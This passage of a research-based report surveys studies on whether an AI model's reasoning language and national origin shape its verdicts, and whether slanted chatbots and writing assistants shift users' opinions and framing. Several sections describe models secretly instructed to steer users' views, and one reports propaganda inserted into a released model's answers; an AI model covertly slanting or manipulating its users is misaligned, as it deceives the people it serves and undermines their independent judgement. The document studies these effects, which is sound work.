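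Cowen's view would gain support if models from both countries used the same frames, and Ng's would if the frames differed by country, especially if that difference remained in the version without nationalities. But if DeepSeek differed from Qwen as much as either differed from Claude, and there is some sign of this in the Hofstede results, a firm choosing a model should care more about which company made it than which country it came from.

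## Does the language a model reasons in change its conclusions?

Changing the language of a model's written reasoning can change its verdicts, at least on moral dilemmas. In the one experiment that isolates this effect, the models were mostly more lenient when reasoning in Chinese, but their moral priorities stayed the same. Most other studies of language vary the language of the question instead, so they cannot show the effect of the reasoning language.

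A single memo can involve up to four languages. Suppose a manager in São Paulo asks Kimi K3 in Portuguese for the memo about a competitor's outputs. The model might write its reasoning in English or Chinese and then the memo in Portuguese. Its internal representations, the long lists of numbers it computes with throughout, may or may not belong to any language. Researchers can set the languages of the question, the written reasoning and the answer fairly directly, though models don't always follow instructions about which language to use. They can only infer what language, if any, the internal representations are in.

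### Linguistic relativity in people

The idea that a model reasoning in Chinese would reach Chinese conclusions draws on linguistic relativity, a view associated mainly with the American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf. The strong form of this view holds that people's language determines what they can think, while the weak form holds only that it influences their thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Whorfianism*, critics commonly dismiss the strong form as implausible and the weak form as banal, because language obviously has some influence.

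Testing whether language shapes thought requires a distinction that speakers of one language must make and speakers of another can ignore. Greek, for example, has separate words for light and dark blue but no word for blue in general. In one experiment, Greek speakers were faster at categorising chips of the two shades. English speakers can still see the difference, so the result supports the view that language influences thought, but not that it determines it.

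Such effects may also be temporary. The psychologist Dan Slobin argues that a language affects people's thinking while they prepare to speak or write in it, and that the effect soon fades. In a 2008 study of bilinguals, the effects of grammatical gender depended on which language participants were using, which fits this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds few studies that rule out Slobin's explanation.

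*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) cites several experiments that found language can also shift moral judgments, with bilingual people often making more utilitarian choices in a foreign language. But those experiments compare a native language with a foreign one, so they provide little evidence about the effects of any particular language's grammar. None of this comes close to showing that speaking Chinese gives someone a different view of copyright.

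One version the encyclopedia sets aside as banal is that "a sentence can frame an event, affecting the way people construe it". This truism matters more for the memo than Whorf's theory does, because a memo in any language can frame copying as theft or as sharing. An English-speaking reader can absorb either frame without any contact with Chinese.

### English in the middle layers

A language model passes text through dozens of layers, each of which transforms the model's internal numbers. Normally the model converts only the last layer's numbers into a word. Researchers use a technique called the logit lens to do this conversion after each layer and see which word the model would be most likely to produce if it stopped there.

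*Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) used this method on Llama 2, which learned mostly from English text. When the model translated a word between two other languages, such as "fleur" from French into Chinese, the middle layers tended to favour the English word, and later layers favoured the Chinese one. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, found a similar pattern for French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, mainly in words that carry a lot of meaning. They also pushed models towards particular outputs by adding numbers to the internal representations. This worked better when they calculated the numbers from English text than from text in the language the model was using.

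*Do Llamas Work in English?* favours the explanation that the model's middle layers represent concepts, and that the English-heavy training data has pulled those concepts closer to English words. Another possible explanation is that the model translates the question into English, thinks, and translates the result back. The logit lens cannot easily distinguish the two because it always returns a word, so even a representation of a flower that belonged to no language would come out as the nearest word.

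*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) gives more reason for caution. It applied three methods of identifying a model's internal language to the same internal states in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The logit lens detected the most English. A variant that corrects for differences between layers detected less, as did a statistical method that compares each state with typical states for each language. The training mix also mattered. In translations between other languages, English was a strong competitor in Llama 2 but a weaker one in Aya-23 and Apertus, which are more multilingual. Nobody can observe a model's internal language directly, so Bayazit and colleagues cannot say which method is right.

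Other experiments suggest that concepts and languages are partly separate inside a model. *LangFIR* (2026) describes one in which researchers separated the concept from the language by copying internal states from one prompt into another. Language still seems to be represented throughout the model, however. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) started from the expectation that early and late layers would reveal the language more clearly than middle ones, but its full title gives the answer as "Everywhere".

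In *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?*, the blogger dnhkng tested newer and larger models, including Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-4.7, with 64 sentences on eight topics in eight languages. In the middle layers, a Hindi sentence about photosynthesis was more similar to a Japanese one on the same subject than to a Hindi sentence about soup. In the overall figures for Qwen, though, sharing a language made two sentences nearly as similar as sharing a topic did. The average similarity was 0.902 for sentences that shared only a topic, 0.891 for those that shared only a language, and 0.829 for those that shared neither. These averages may include the early and late layers, where language matters most.

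The sentence about law also shows how little such tests reveal about worldview. In it, a contract becomes enforceable when the parties agree to clear terms and "exchange consideration", which means each side gives something in return. English and American law require consideration, but Chinese and French law do not. A model can therefore represent the sentence identically in all eight languages and still be applying an Anglo-American idea in each.

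### Which language models write their reasoning in

For most questions researchers have examined, the leading Chinese open-weight models write their reasoning in English. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, studied models including Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B on translated mathematics problems and on questions about regional knowledge. The models almost always reasoned in English, even when they answered in another language. GLM-4.7 did much the same for most languages, with slight exceptions for Chinese and Swahili.

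The evidence for questions in Chinese is less consistent. Li and colleagues gave models moral dilemmas in Chinese and told them to reason in English. Compliance ranged from 0% to 97% and was lowest among the Chinese models, which suggests that some of them kept reasoning in Chinese. Most of these models were older than the ones Skorobogat and colleagues tested, which may partly explain the difference, but the task may matter too. A model could learn to reason in English about mathematics problems and still reason about a family quarrel in the user's language.

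Specialised models can behave differently again. *HealMed* (2026) examined 15 answers per language from HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, a medical model. The model reasoned in Chinese for all 15 Chinese answers and mainly in Japanese for seven of the nine Japanese answers with visible reasoning, but it still reasoned in English about Thai questions. The sample is tiny, but it shows that a model does not have to reason in one fixed language.

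Developers can also choose the language a model reasons in. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports that the developers of Magistral and MAI-Thinking-1 rewarded the models during training for not switching languages partway through. Other researchers have fine-tuned a model to reason in Portuguese, so the firm in São Paulo would not have to accept a model's default language.

None of these studies covers Kimi K3, the current DeepSeek models, or requests for business advice. For the memo, the best guess is that the model reasons in English when the user writes in English or Portuguese. When the user writes in Chinese, it could reason in either English or Chinese.

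### Changing only the reasoning language

The simplest way to change a model's reasoning language is to tell it which language to use. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) used instructions such as "Please always think in German", written in German, but notes that models may still fall back on English. A more forceful method is to write the first few words of the reasoning in the chosen language and let the model continue. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with the phrase "Okay, the user is asking", translated into each language, while keeping the question and answer in English. According to its title, the reasoning language affected how varied the outputs were.

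Li and colleagues tested whether the language a model reasons in also affects its verdicts. They had nine models judge 847 personal disputes from an English-language Reddit forum, where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese collection. Each model judged every story in four combinations, with the story in English or Chinese and the reasoning in English or Chinese.

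On the Reddit stories, changing the reasoning language moved the share of "in the wrong" verdicts by an average of 7.2 percentage points, while changing the story's language moved it by 3.5. The figures for the Chinese collection were nearly the same, at 6.9 and 3.3 points. Most models were more lenient when both story and reasoning were in Chinese than when both were in English. Changing the reasoning language moved the share by more than 20 points for Baidu's Ernie and by less than 3 for Claude Sonnet 4.

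However, changing the language of the story reversed about as many individual verdicts as changing the reasoning language did, and considerably more in some models. The likely explanation is that translating a story makes some verdicts harsher and others milder, so the changes largely cancel out, while a new reasoning language tends to push verdicts in one direction.

In one case, wealthy parents refused to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she took a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and supported them in Chinese. The models seem to have applied the same moral priorities more leniently in Chinese. Li and colleagues estimated how strongly considerations such as harm, loyalty and authority predicted a harsh verdict. Across all the stories, the rankings were similar in every language condition, with an average correlation of 0.88.

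Language may not be the only cause. The instructions told the model that it was "a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", which encourages it to imitate a Chinese person. Telling it to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the effect without removing it. The Chinese reasoning was also only about a quarter as long as the English, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts. The experiment tested only two languages, so it cannot show whether another, such as Arabic, would have had the same effect.

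A model that is more forgiving of the parents might also be more forgiving of a firm that copies a competitor, but nobody has tested this. Researchers could use the same design for the memo, keeping the question and answer in English, changing only the reasoning language, and recording both the recommendation and the frame.

### Political leanings in 14 languages

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) varied the language of the question. The study gave the Political Compass Test to seven open-weight models (three versions of Qwen3, two of Llama 3.1 and two of Aya Expanse). The test asks people to agree or disagree with 62 statements and places them on two scales, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. Each model answered in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the instructions.

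Answers in English were among the most libertarian-left, particularly from the larger models. Answers in Turkish and Slovenian were often closer to the centre or further right. For the largest Qwen3 model, answers differed significantly between 43 of the 91 possible pairs of languages on the social scale and 33 on the economic scale. This model, from a Chinese developer, therefore showed the same general pattern as the others, although Chinese was not among the 14 languages tested.

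The cause could be the political content of the training text in each language, the translation of the statements, or a model's weaker grasp of some languages. It could also be the language the model reasoned in, which the researchers did not control. The test also reflects Western political categories. Like other forced-choice tests, it does not show what a model would write for a Turkish user.

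In a second experiment, Gurgurov and colleagues used English texts to find the difference between Llama-3.1-8B's internal representations of liberal and conservative writing, then added that difference while the model answered. The answers shifted in the intended direction in English and also in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, though the model gave more unusable answers in some of these languages. The model apparently represents political leaning in a form that several languages share, even though its leaning before the intervention varies with the language.

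### A crisis game in Turkish

*The Shibboleth Effect* (Mehmetcik, 2026) tested for language effects in a simulated conflict. Six models played countries and institutions in an invented maritime dispute that resembled the one between Turkey and Greece. They played ten five-round games in English and ten in Turkish. GPT-4o then scored their statements from 0 to 1 for threats and ultimatums, and separately for concessions.

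The models' scores did not all move in the same direction. In Turkish, Llama 4's average score for threats rose from 0.645 to 0.765, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 0.480 to 0.185 and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 0.870 to 0.755. GPT-4o's barely changed. The combined average for GPT-4o, Llama 4 and Mistral Large was almost the same in both languages.

Mehmetcik counts the results for Llama 4, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 as statistically significant after correcting for 12 comparisons, but only the Llama 4 result clearly passes. DeepSeek-R1's published p-value is 0.006, above the correction's limit of 0.005 for the third-smallest p-value. Each model also played the same role throughout, so Llama 4 could have been harsher in Turkish because it played the country that resembles Greece, which Turkish texts may portray as an opponent.

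The paper also says DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning restrained it, because the model repeatedly referred to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea before making a statement. But the model was playing an international auditor whose job was to uphold that convention. The reasoning quoted from one of the Turkish games is in English. If that is the original wording, DeepSeek-R1 still reasoned in English when the briefing and statements were in Turkish.

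### Cause and effect in Chinese word order

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) addressed linguistic relativity directly in *Under the Shadow of Babel*. They wrote 400 short chains of events in English and Chinese, such as a toaster heating, bread toasting and an aroma spreading, and asked models for the final result. Half of the test put the cause first, and the other half put the result first, an order that is common in English but rare in Chinese.

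Wang and colleagues' main model, Qwen1.5-1.8B, did much worse on the reversed Chinese sentences. They suggest that it had learned to expect the cause at the start of a Chinese sentence and so misread sentences that began with the effect. However, larger versions of the same model showed no such drop in their tests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | English, cause first | English, effect first | Chinese, cause first | Chinese, effect first |
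|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 91.0 | 88.5 | 91.2 | 76.8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 93.2 | 95.5 | 93.5 | 95.5 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 96.8 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.5 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 92.8 | 90.5 | 91.8 | 94.0 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 95.5 | 97.0 | 92.2 | 96.2 |

Mistral-7B, from a different developer, lost 7 points in Chinese and 2 in English, so the problem is not unique to one small model. But it looks like a weakness with unfamiliar sentences that better models overcome, and Kimi K3 has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the model with the largest drop. Wang and colleagues also found that the small model gave more weight to subjects in Chinese and to verbs in English. When it answered correctly, though, its internal representations in the two languages became very similar, so a model can apparently process a sentence differently in each language and still reach the same conclusion.

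### What reaches the reader

Suppose Kimi K3 reasoned entirely in Chinese and then wrote a memo in English. An English-speaking manager who read the memo would only be reading English, not using Chinese in any way the human experiments cover. The Greek speakers had used their colour words all their lives, and Slobin's effect occurs while people compose their own sentences.

Chinese reasoning could still affect the manager through the memo's content, such as a more lenient recommendation, a different reason listed first or an awkwardly translated official phrase. In the same way, a client may adopt the arguments of a consultant who thinks in Mandarin and reports in English, but will not pick up the categories of Chinese grammar. Researchers therefore have to compare the finished memos to find out whether the reasoning language matters to users.

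Some apps also display the written reasoning. A manager who reads it sees arguments that the memo leaves out, which might also influence them. If the reasoning is in Chinese, a manager who does not read the language cannot check how the model reached its advice.

Linguistic relativity becomes more relevant when a model leads people to write in a different language. Skorobogat and colleagues had open-weight models translate passages through a series of languages and back into English. The models scored above 88 out of 100 with widely used languages but below 50 with languages that have little training text, a level at which the output is unusable. People who speak those languages therefore have a practical reason to write to a model in English. Slobin would expect English to affect their thinking while they compose in it, and they would get the answers that models give to English speakers.

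## Does a slanted model change its user's opinions?

When researchers tell a chatbot to argue for one side, it can shift its users' opinions, usually by a modest amount that shrinks over the following weeks. The effect almost disappears when the arguments come up only occasionally in ordinary use. Because the researchers wrote the slant into the model's instructions, the results are only indirect evidence of how Kimi K3 or DeepSeek affects its users.

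### Writing with a slanted assistant

Early studies suggested slanted autocomplete could affect people's reviews of films and restaurants. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether it could also change people's opinions on a public issue. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others, split into two groups, had a writing assistant built on GPT-3 that suggested the next words whenever they paused. In one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and in the other, that it is bad.

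People who used the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. People's opinions also changed. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

The groups' average answers differed by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction (a Cohen's d of about 0.2). The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one with the slanted assistant would hold the view closer to the assistant's about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the assistant had no effect.

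Laziness explains only part of this effect. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help and accepted only 11.5% from the assistant unchanged, and even those who spent four to six minutes writing produced posts closer to the assistant's view. Few noticed the slant. Only 10% of participants whose views the assistant supported called its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose views it contradicted. However, the team asked about participants' earlier opinions only after the task, when the assistant had already slightly influenced their answers.

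Much of the same team removed that weakness in a larger follow-up, which consisted of two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*). Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some had an assistant that favoured testing, while others read a list of the same arguments and then wrote without help.

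The assistant moved people's opinions by almost half a point on a five-point scale compared with having no help, and by more than the list did. Opinions also shifted among the people who had the assistant but accepted none of its words, about 30% of that group. This shift is hard to explain by who chose to ignore the suggestions, because in the 2023 experiment the people who ignored them were more likely to disagree with them.

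For the second experiment, the team recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People with the assistant moved from their earlier positions towards the one it favoured, while people without it did not. The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others straight afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three quarters of the people with AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

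Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible reasons why writing with a slanted assistant might change people's opinions more than reading its arguments. People may change an opinion to match what they just wrote, because a mismatch is uncomfortable. They may infer their opinion from their own text, or the arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. The experiments could not distinguish between these explanations, but any of them would apply to a manager who edits a model's memo about copying a competitor and then signs it. The memo might influence that manager more than it influences a colleague who only reads it.

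### A slanted summary of balanced evidence

A model can also slant a text just by leaving things out. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic had the same twelve results: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary that GPT-4o had written from those results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

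People who saw a summary of benefits judged the product or practice more favourably than people who saw no summary (d = 0.25), and people who saw a summary of harms judged it less favourably (d = 0.27). The summaries contained only information already on the page, so selection and emphasis were enough to change people's judgements. This is similar to the case of a memo in which a manager finds no errors.

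People's intentions were harder to change. Summaries of harms changed both intentions, such as whether to drink raw milk, and support for regulation by a little over 0.2 standard deviations. Summaries of benefits did not reliably change either. They had more influence on the attitudes of people who knew less about the topic, which matters because people often ask chatbots about subjects they know little about.

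Participants spent less than five minutes on the whole study and could not click on any result. Someone making a real decision might open a page that contradicts the summary. But a memo normally comes without the twelve results underneath it, so its reader would have less to check it against.

### An American or a Chinese label

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, tested whether 403 US adults would discount a chatbot's arguments if told it was Chinese. They introduced the chatbot to some as the American "DiscoveryAI" and to others as the Chinese "ZhengheAI". Each participant then debated it for three rounds, either on whether national security requires some government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid. The chatbot always argued against the participant's original position.

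Average agreement with the chatbot's side rose from 25 to 36 on a scale from 0 to 100 (reported as d = 0.59). The label made no detectable difference, and the experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of 0.28 or more. People trusted the supposedly Chinese chatbot's intentions less before the debate but thought it equally competent. Only 10 of their 1,209 messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin.

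The 0.59 compares the same people before and after, while the 0.2 for autocomplete compares two groups, so the figures are not directly comparable. The chatbot study also had no group that held a neutral conversation. Everyone began on the side opposite the chatbot's, and people who answer a question twice tend to move towards the middle, so persuasion may account for only part of the rise.

Every participant in Liu and colleagues' experiment talked to GPT-4o, so it tested the effect of the label, not the effect of a Chinese model's slant. A Chinese model might choose different arguments or phrase them differently. They also point out that China had nothing to gain on either topic. A Chinese label might matter more in a debate about Taiwan or semiconductor exports.

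The result still weakens the idea that people who knowingly choose DeepSeek are much safer than people who unknowingly use it through a shop's help window. The failure of warnings in the autocomplete experiment weakens it too. However, Liu and colleagues cite a study by DiGiuseppe and Robison in which people were harder to persuade when they thought a model was politically biased. The results may differ because Americans react more strongly to the opposing party than to another country.

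### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all of these experiments, researchers showed people a slanted text. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead let people use an assistant for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After about four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to groups.

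One group's assistant was secretly instructed to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to add a sentence or two of argument when subjects such as jobs, money or taxes came up, at most once per conversation. A second group used the normal assistant for the same eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot argued against their view at length. A third group received no persuasion.

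The eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open argument moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, the effect of the hidden arguments corresponds to 1 percentage point of support, which could easily be due to chance, and the effect of the open argument corresponds to 21 points.

Part of the explanation is that basic income seldom came up, even though the team had chosen it because it is relevant to many everyday topics. The assistant mentioned it in about 3.4% of its conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen to give the assistant more chances to raise it. Even then, 40% never saw it mentioned. Politics is generally uncommon in chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite an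 Anthropic analysis in which about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

However, the rarity of the arguments is only part of the explanation. When the team adjusted for people who never received an argument, the estimate rose only to 0.068. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for an argument received more than twice as many as those with the fewest openings, but their opinions moved no further.

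The arguments may have been too short. The sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that length and speed account for much of AI's persuasive power. Their AI models normally wrote 294 words per reply and moved people by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers limited the models to about 51 words per reply and human speed, the effect fell to about 10 points, the same as for elite debaters who had trained against the AI.

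A shorter test on Velez and colleagues' platform suggests that a slanted assistant changes opinions more when people set out to discuss the topic on which it is slanted. Some weeks before the main experiment, they secretly told the assistant either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account, and then paid participants to discuss social media with it. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the hidden arguments about basic income, though the different issue could also explain some of that gap.

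The memo resembles this shorter test because a manager who asks whether the firm may train on a competitor's outputs gets the slant at length in the requested text, rather than in an aside during a conversation about something else. But few managers ask that question often, so a slant on intellectual property might noticeably affect the people who handle such disputes and have almost no effect on the other employees who use the same model.

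Users who were shown the hidden arguments were slightly more likely than the third group to call the assistant biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and slightly less willing to keep using it (by 0.11). In the autocomplete experiments, by contrast, most people noticed no bias, perhaps because a one-sided suggestion looks less out of place when it concerns the essay they are already writing.

### DeepSeek and Claude

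Before their main study, Velez and colleagues compared a Chinese model with an American one. They randomly assigned 1,000 people to discuss basic income with DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5, or to have an unrelated conversation. The researchers instructed both models to argue against the person's view. DeepSeek moved opinions less than Claude did, by 0.56 standard deviations compared with 0.82. Because both models were told which side to argue, the comparison measures how persuasive they are, not which side they would take without instructions.

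The main experiment came closer to testing this, though by accident. DeepSeek was the default model, and only 28% of participants switched to Claude even once during the eight weeks, so most people in the groups without hidden arguments used an ordinary Chinese model throughout. Any slant of DeepSeek's own could have reached them, but it would have reached every group equally, and participants chose whether to switch. To see a difference, the researchers would have had to assign the model at random and ask about subjects on which DeepSeek and Claude are known to differ.

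### How long the shifts last

Some teams questioned their participants again later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) covers British adults who had discussed politics with GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned their participants again after a median of ten months. Velez and colleagues repeated their questions about social media in several later surveys. The table shows how much of the original shift remained, calculated from the published effects where the researchers did not give a percentage.

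| Study | Time since the first measurement | Share of the shift remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, social media | 3 weeks | 58% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Velez and colleagues, social media | 8 weeks | 35% |
| Velez and colleagues, social media | about 9 weeks | 16% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 10 months (median) | 15% |

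The last two figures from Velez and colleagues are too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the apparent drop between them is probably noise. But together, the studies suggest that at least half of a shift disappears within about a month and that a small remainder can last much longer. In the ten-month follow-up, the effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Changes in feelings about other people may fade similarly. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats had a five-minute chat about either Republicans' views on environmental policy or cats and dogs. A week later, those who had discussed Republicans felt only slightly warmer towards them.

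*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's influence on moral judgments was larger two weeks after the conversation than immediately after it. But only about 50 people took part, and the two-week result barely reached statistical significance after the researchers removed two outliers.

These are mostly the effects of a single conversation, but someone who uses a model every day might encounter its slant again before the last effect wears off. The eight-week experiment showed no sign that the effects of repeated exposure build up. In weekly surveys, the group with hidden arguments never differed detectably from the others, and the estimates did not rise. However, each estimate had a margin of error of nearly 0.04 standard deviations, so a slow increase of that size could have gone undetected.

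Recent exposure may also matter most. The effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations had offered an opening to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous week. This is weak evidence, because people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from others in many ways. If recent exposure does matter most, a slanted model might keep a user's opinion slightly away from its usual position for as long as they used the model, without pushing it steadily further.

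### From instructed persuasion to unprompted slant

The models instructed to take a side argued for it almost all the time. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested supported the side the researchers had chosen. A released model's slant appears much less often. Huang and colleagues found propaganda in 6.83% of DeepSeek-R1's answers in Simplified Chinese, and in 4.83% of those from OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Someone who switched from the American model to the Chinese one would have seen about one more such answer in every fifty. The gap disappeared in English.

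This is much closer to the hidden arguments about basic income, which appeared in 3.4% of conversations, than to an assistant that takes one side in nearly every sentence. For most users and most subjects, the effect on any single opinion is therefore probably closer to 0.034 standard deviations than to 0.36. The slant appears far more often on a few topics, such as Taiwan or the treatment of political opposition, where some Chinese models insert official messages into most of their answers. But the people who ask about these topics probably follow politics most closely, and Velez and colleagues note that such people's opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

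A released model also has no instruction to oppose its user. The chatbots in the studies by Liu and colleagues and by Velez and colleagues argued against whatever each person believed, which left plenty of room for opinions to change. DeepSeek will often agree with its user. If a manager already thinks that training on a competitor's outputs is fair, a memo with the same conclusion is unlikely to change that opinion much, although it might make the manager more confident.

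A real slant could change opinions more than these experiments suggest. A model that is slightly slanted on property, protest and authority might shift opinions on each by a tiny amount, and a survey about one policy would miss nearly all of the combined effect. Velez and colleagues also gave their instructions only through the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before each conversation, and they note that special training can make models more persuasive than instructions alone. Their participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which could have made them more wary.

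The surveys mostly measured people's positions, such as how strongly they support a basic income or whether they think raw milk is harmful, so they would have missed a change in how people frame these issues.

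## When people hand thinking to a model, do they take over its way of framing a question?

People who write with a model often build on its ideas and framing, even when they reword the text and feel in control of it. Researchers have not yet shown that people keep using that framing when they think without the model.

A user can take over a frame without changing any opinion. Suppose a model gives the manager in the memo example three options: buy a licence, pay staff to write examples, or accept the legal risk. The manager may reject the model's recommendation and dispute all its reasons, but still pick one of the three. The manager never considers training the model and then publishing its weights, an option that starts from the public interest.

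*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) summarises the media scholar Robert Entman's theory of framing, which explains how users can take over a model's framing even when it says nothing false. A text can make some facts prominent, stress one cause over another, or attach a moral judgement. Users may even welcome the model's help. A participant in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) liked that the chatbot did the work of "finding options", which left only the choice between them.

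### From Otto's notebook to a chatbot's assumptions

Theories of offloading usually start from *The Extended Mind*, a 1998 paper by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and looks them up where other people would remember them. They argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for other people.

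Psychologists study similar behaviour without settling where the mind ends. In a 2016 review, Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert defined cognitive offloading as using physical action to reduce the mental work a task requires. Their examples include tilting one's head to read rotated text and setting a reminder on a phone.

Neither theory goes as far as saying that people who let a tool do part of their thinking also adopt the assumptions built into it. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) come close to saying this about language models in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*. They argue that earlier technologies mostly stored or retrieved information, while language models also put thoughts into words and justify them.

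Otto's notebook is a poor guide to chatbots, however. Clark and Chalmers counted the notebook as part of Otto's mind partly because he trusts its entries automatically, and they suggested that it may also matter that he accepted each entry when he wrote it. A manager who reads a memo written by Kimi K3 hasn't seen its contents before and may doubt them. The memo is more like advice from a colleague, and people don't adopt all their colleagues' assumptions.

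The theory also leaves open whether the effect lasts after people stop using the tool. Otto doesn't know the address without his notebook. If frames work the same way, the manager will argue in the model's terms while using it and go back to the old ones afterwards. This would still matter in a firm that used the model every day, but the manager would be depending on the model rather than adopting a new worldview. Sourati and colleagues' own comparison with schools and books supports this possibility. People have to internalise what a school teaches before they can apply it, whereas a model does the reasoning for them. A way of reasoning that someone has never internalised seems less likely to last once they stop using the model.

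Research on offloading better supports a different worry, that people lose skills. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung, 2026) cites studies suggesting that repeated offloading can weaken people's ability to do the tasks they hand over. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) argues on philosophical grounds, without data, that people who rely on accurate models may hold correct beliefs but no longer understand the reasons for them. A manager could lose practice at weighing a contract against the public interest without adopting the model's preference for contracts, but would probably find that preference harder to notice.

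### Judging ideas instead of producing them

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how a model's framing gets into people's writing. In the study, 19 people were asked to write a post about the effects of social media on society, using an autocomplete assistant whose suggestions supported one side. Right after each session, an interviewer replayed it and asked the writer what they had been thinking when particular suggestions appeared.

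Suggestions appeared whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, often before the writer had finished forming a thought. The writers then stopped looking for their own ideas and began deciding whether they agreed with the assistant's. Many accepted sentences they would not have written, as long as the sentences did not contradict their views. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about topics like fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong".

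The writers then changed words and added personal examples to make the text their own, but they usually kept the underlying framing. One described the result as "the same ideas, but just written differently". Even rejected suggestions could affect what people wrote. Two people who disagreed with the assistant defended their own side by replying to its points, so they argued about subjects it had introduced.

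In a larger test, Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 sessions from Jakesch and colleagues' autocomplete experiment. When writers saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that their text covered it were 3.97 times as high as when they saw none. Counting only words they typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. If 20% of writers would have mentioned addiction without a suggestion, seeing one would raise that share to about 50%, or about 29% counting only words they typed themselves.

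The ratios probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it based its suggestions on what people had already typed. Someone who began a sentence about addiction would get suggestions about addiction. The comparison between randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and people with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections. Both groups also covered a narrower range of topics.

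Topic is only a rough measure of framing, since two writers might both bring up addiction, one as a personal weakness and the other as a design fault. The assistant was also an old model that the researchers had told to take sides. The analysis ends with the finished post, so it cannot show whether the writers would have raised the same topics a week later.

### Diwali with and without suggestions

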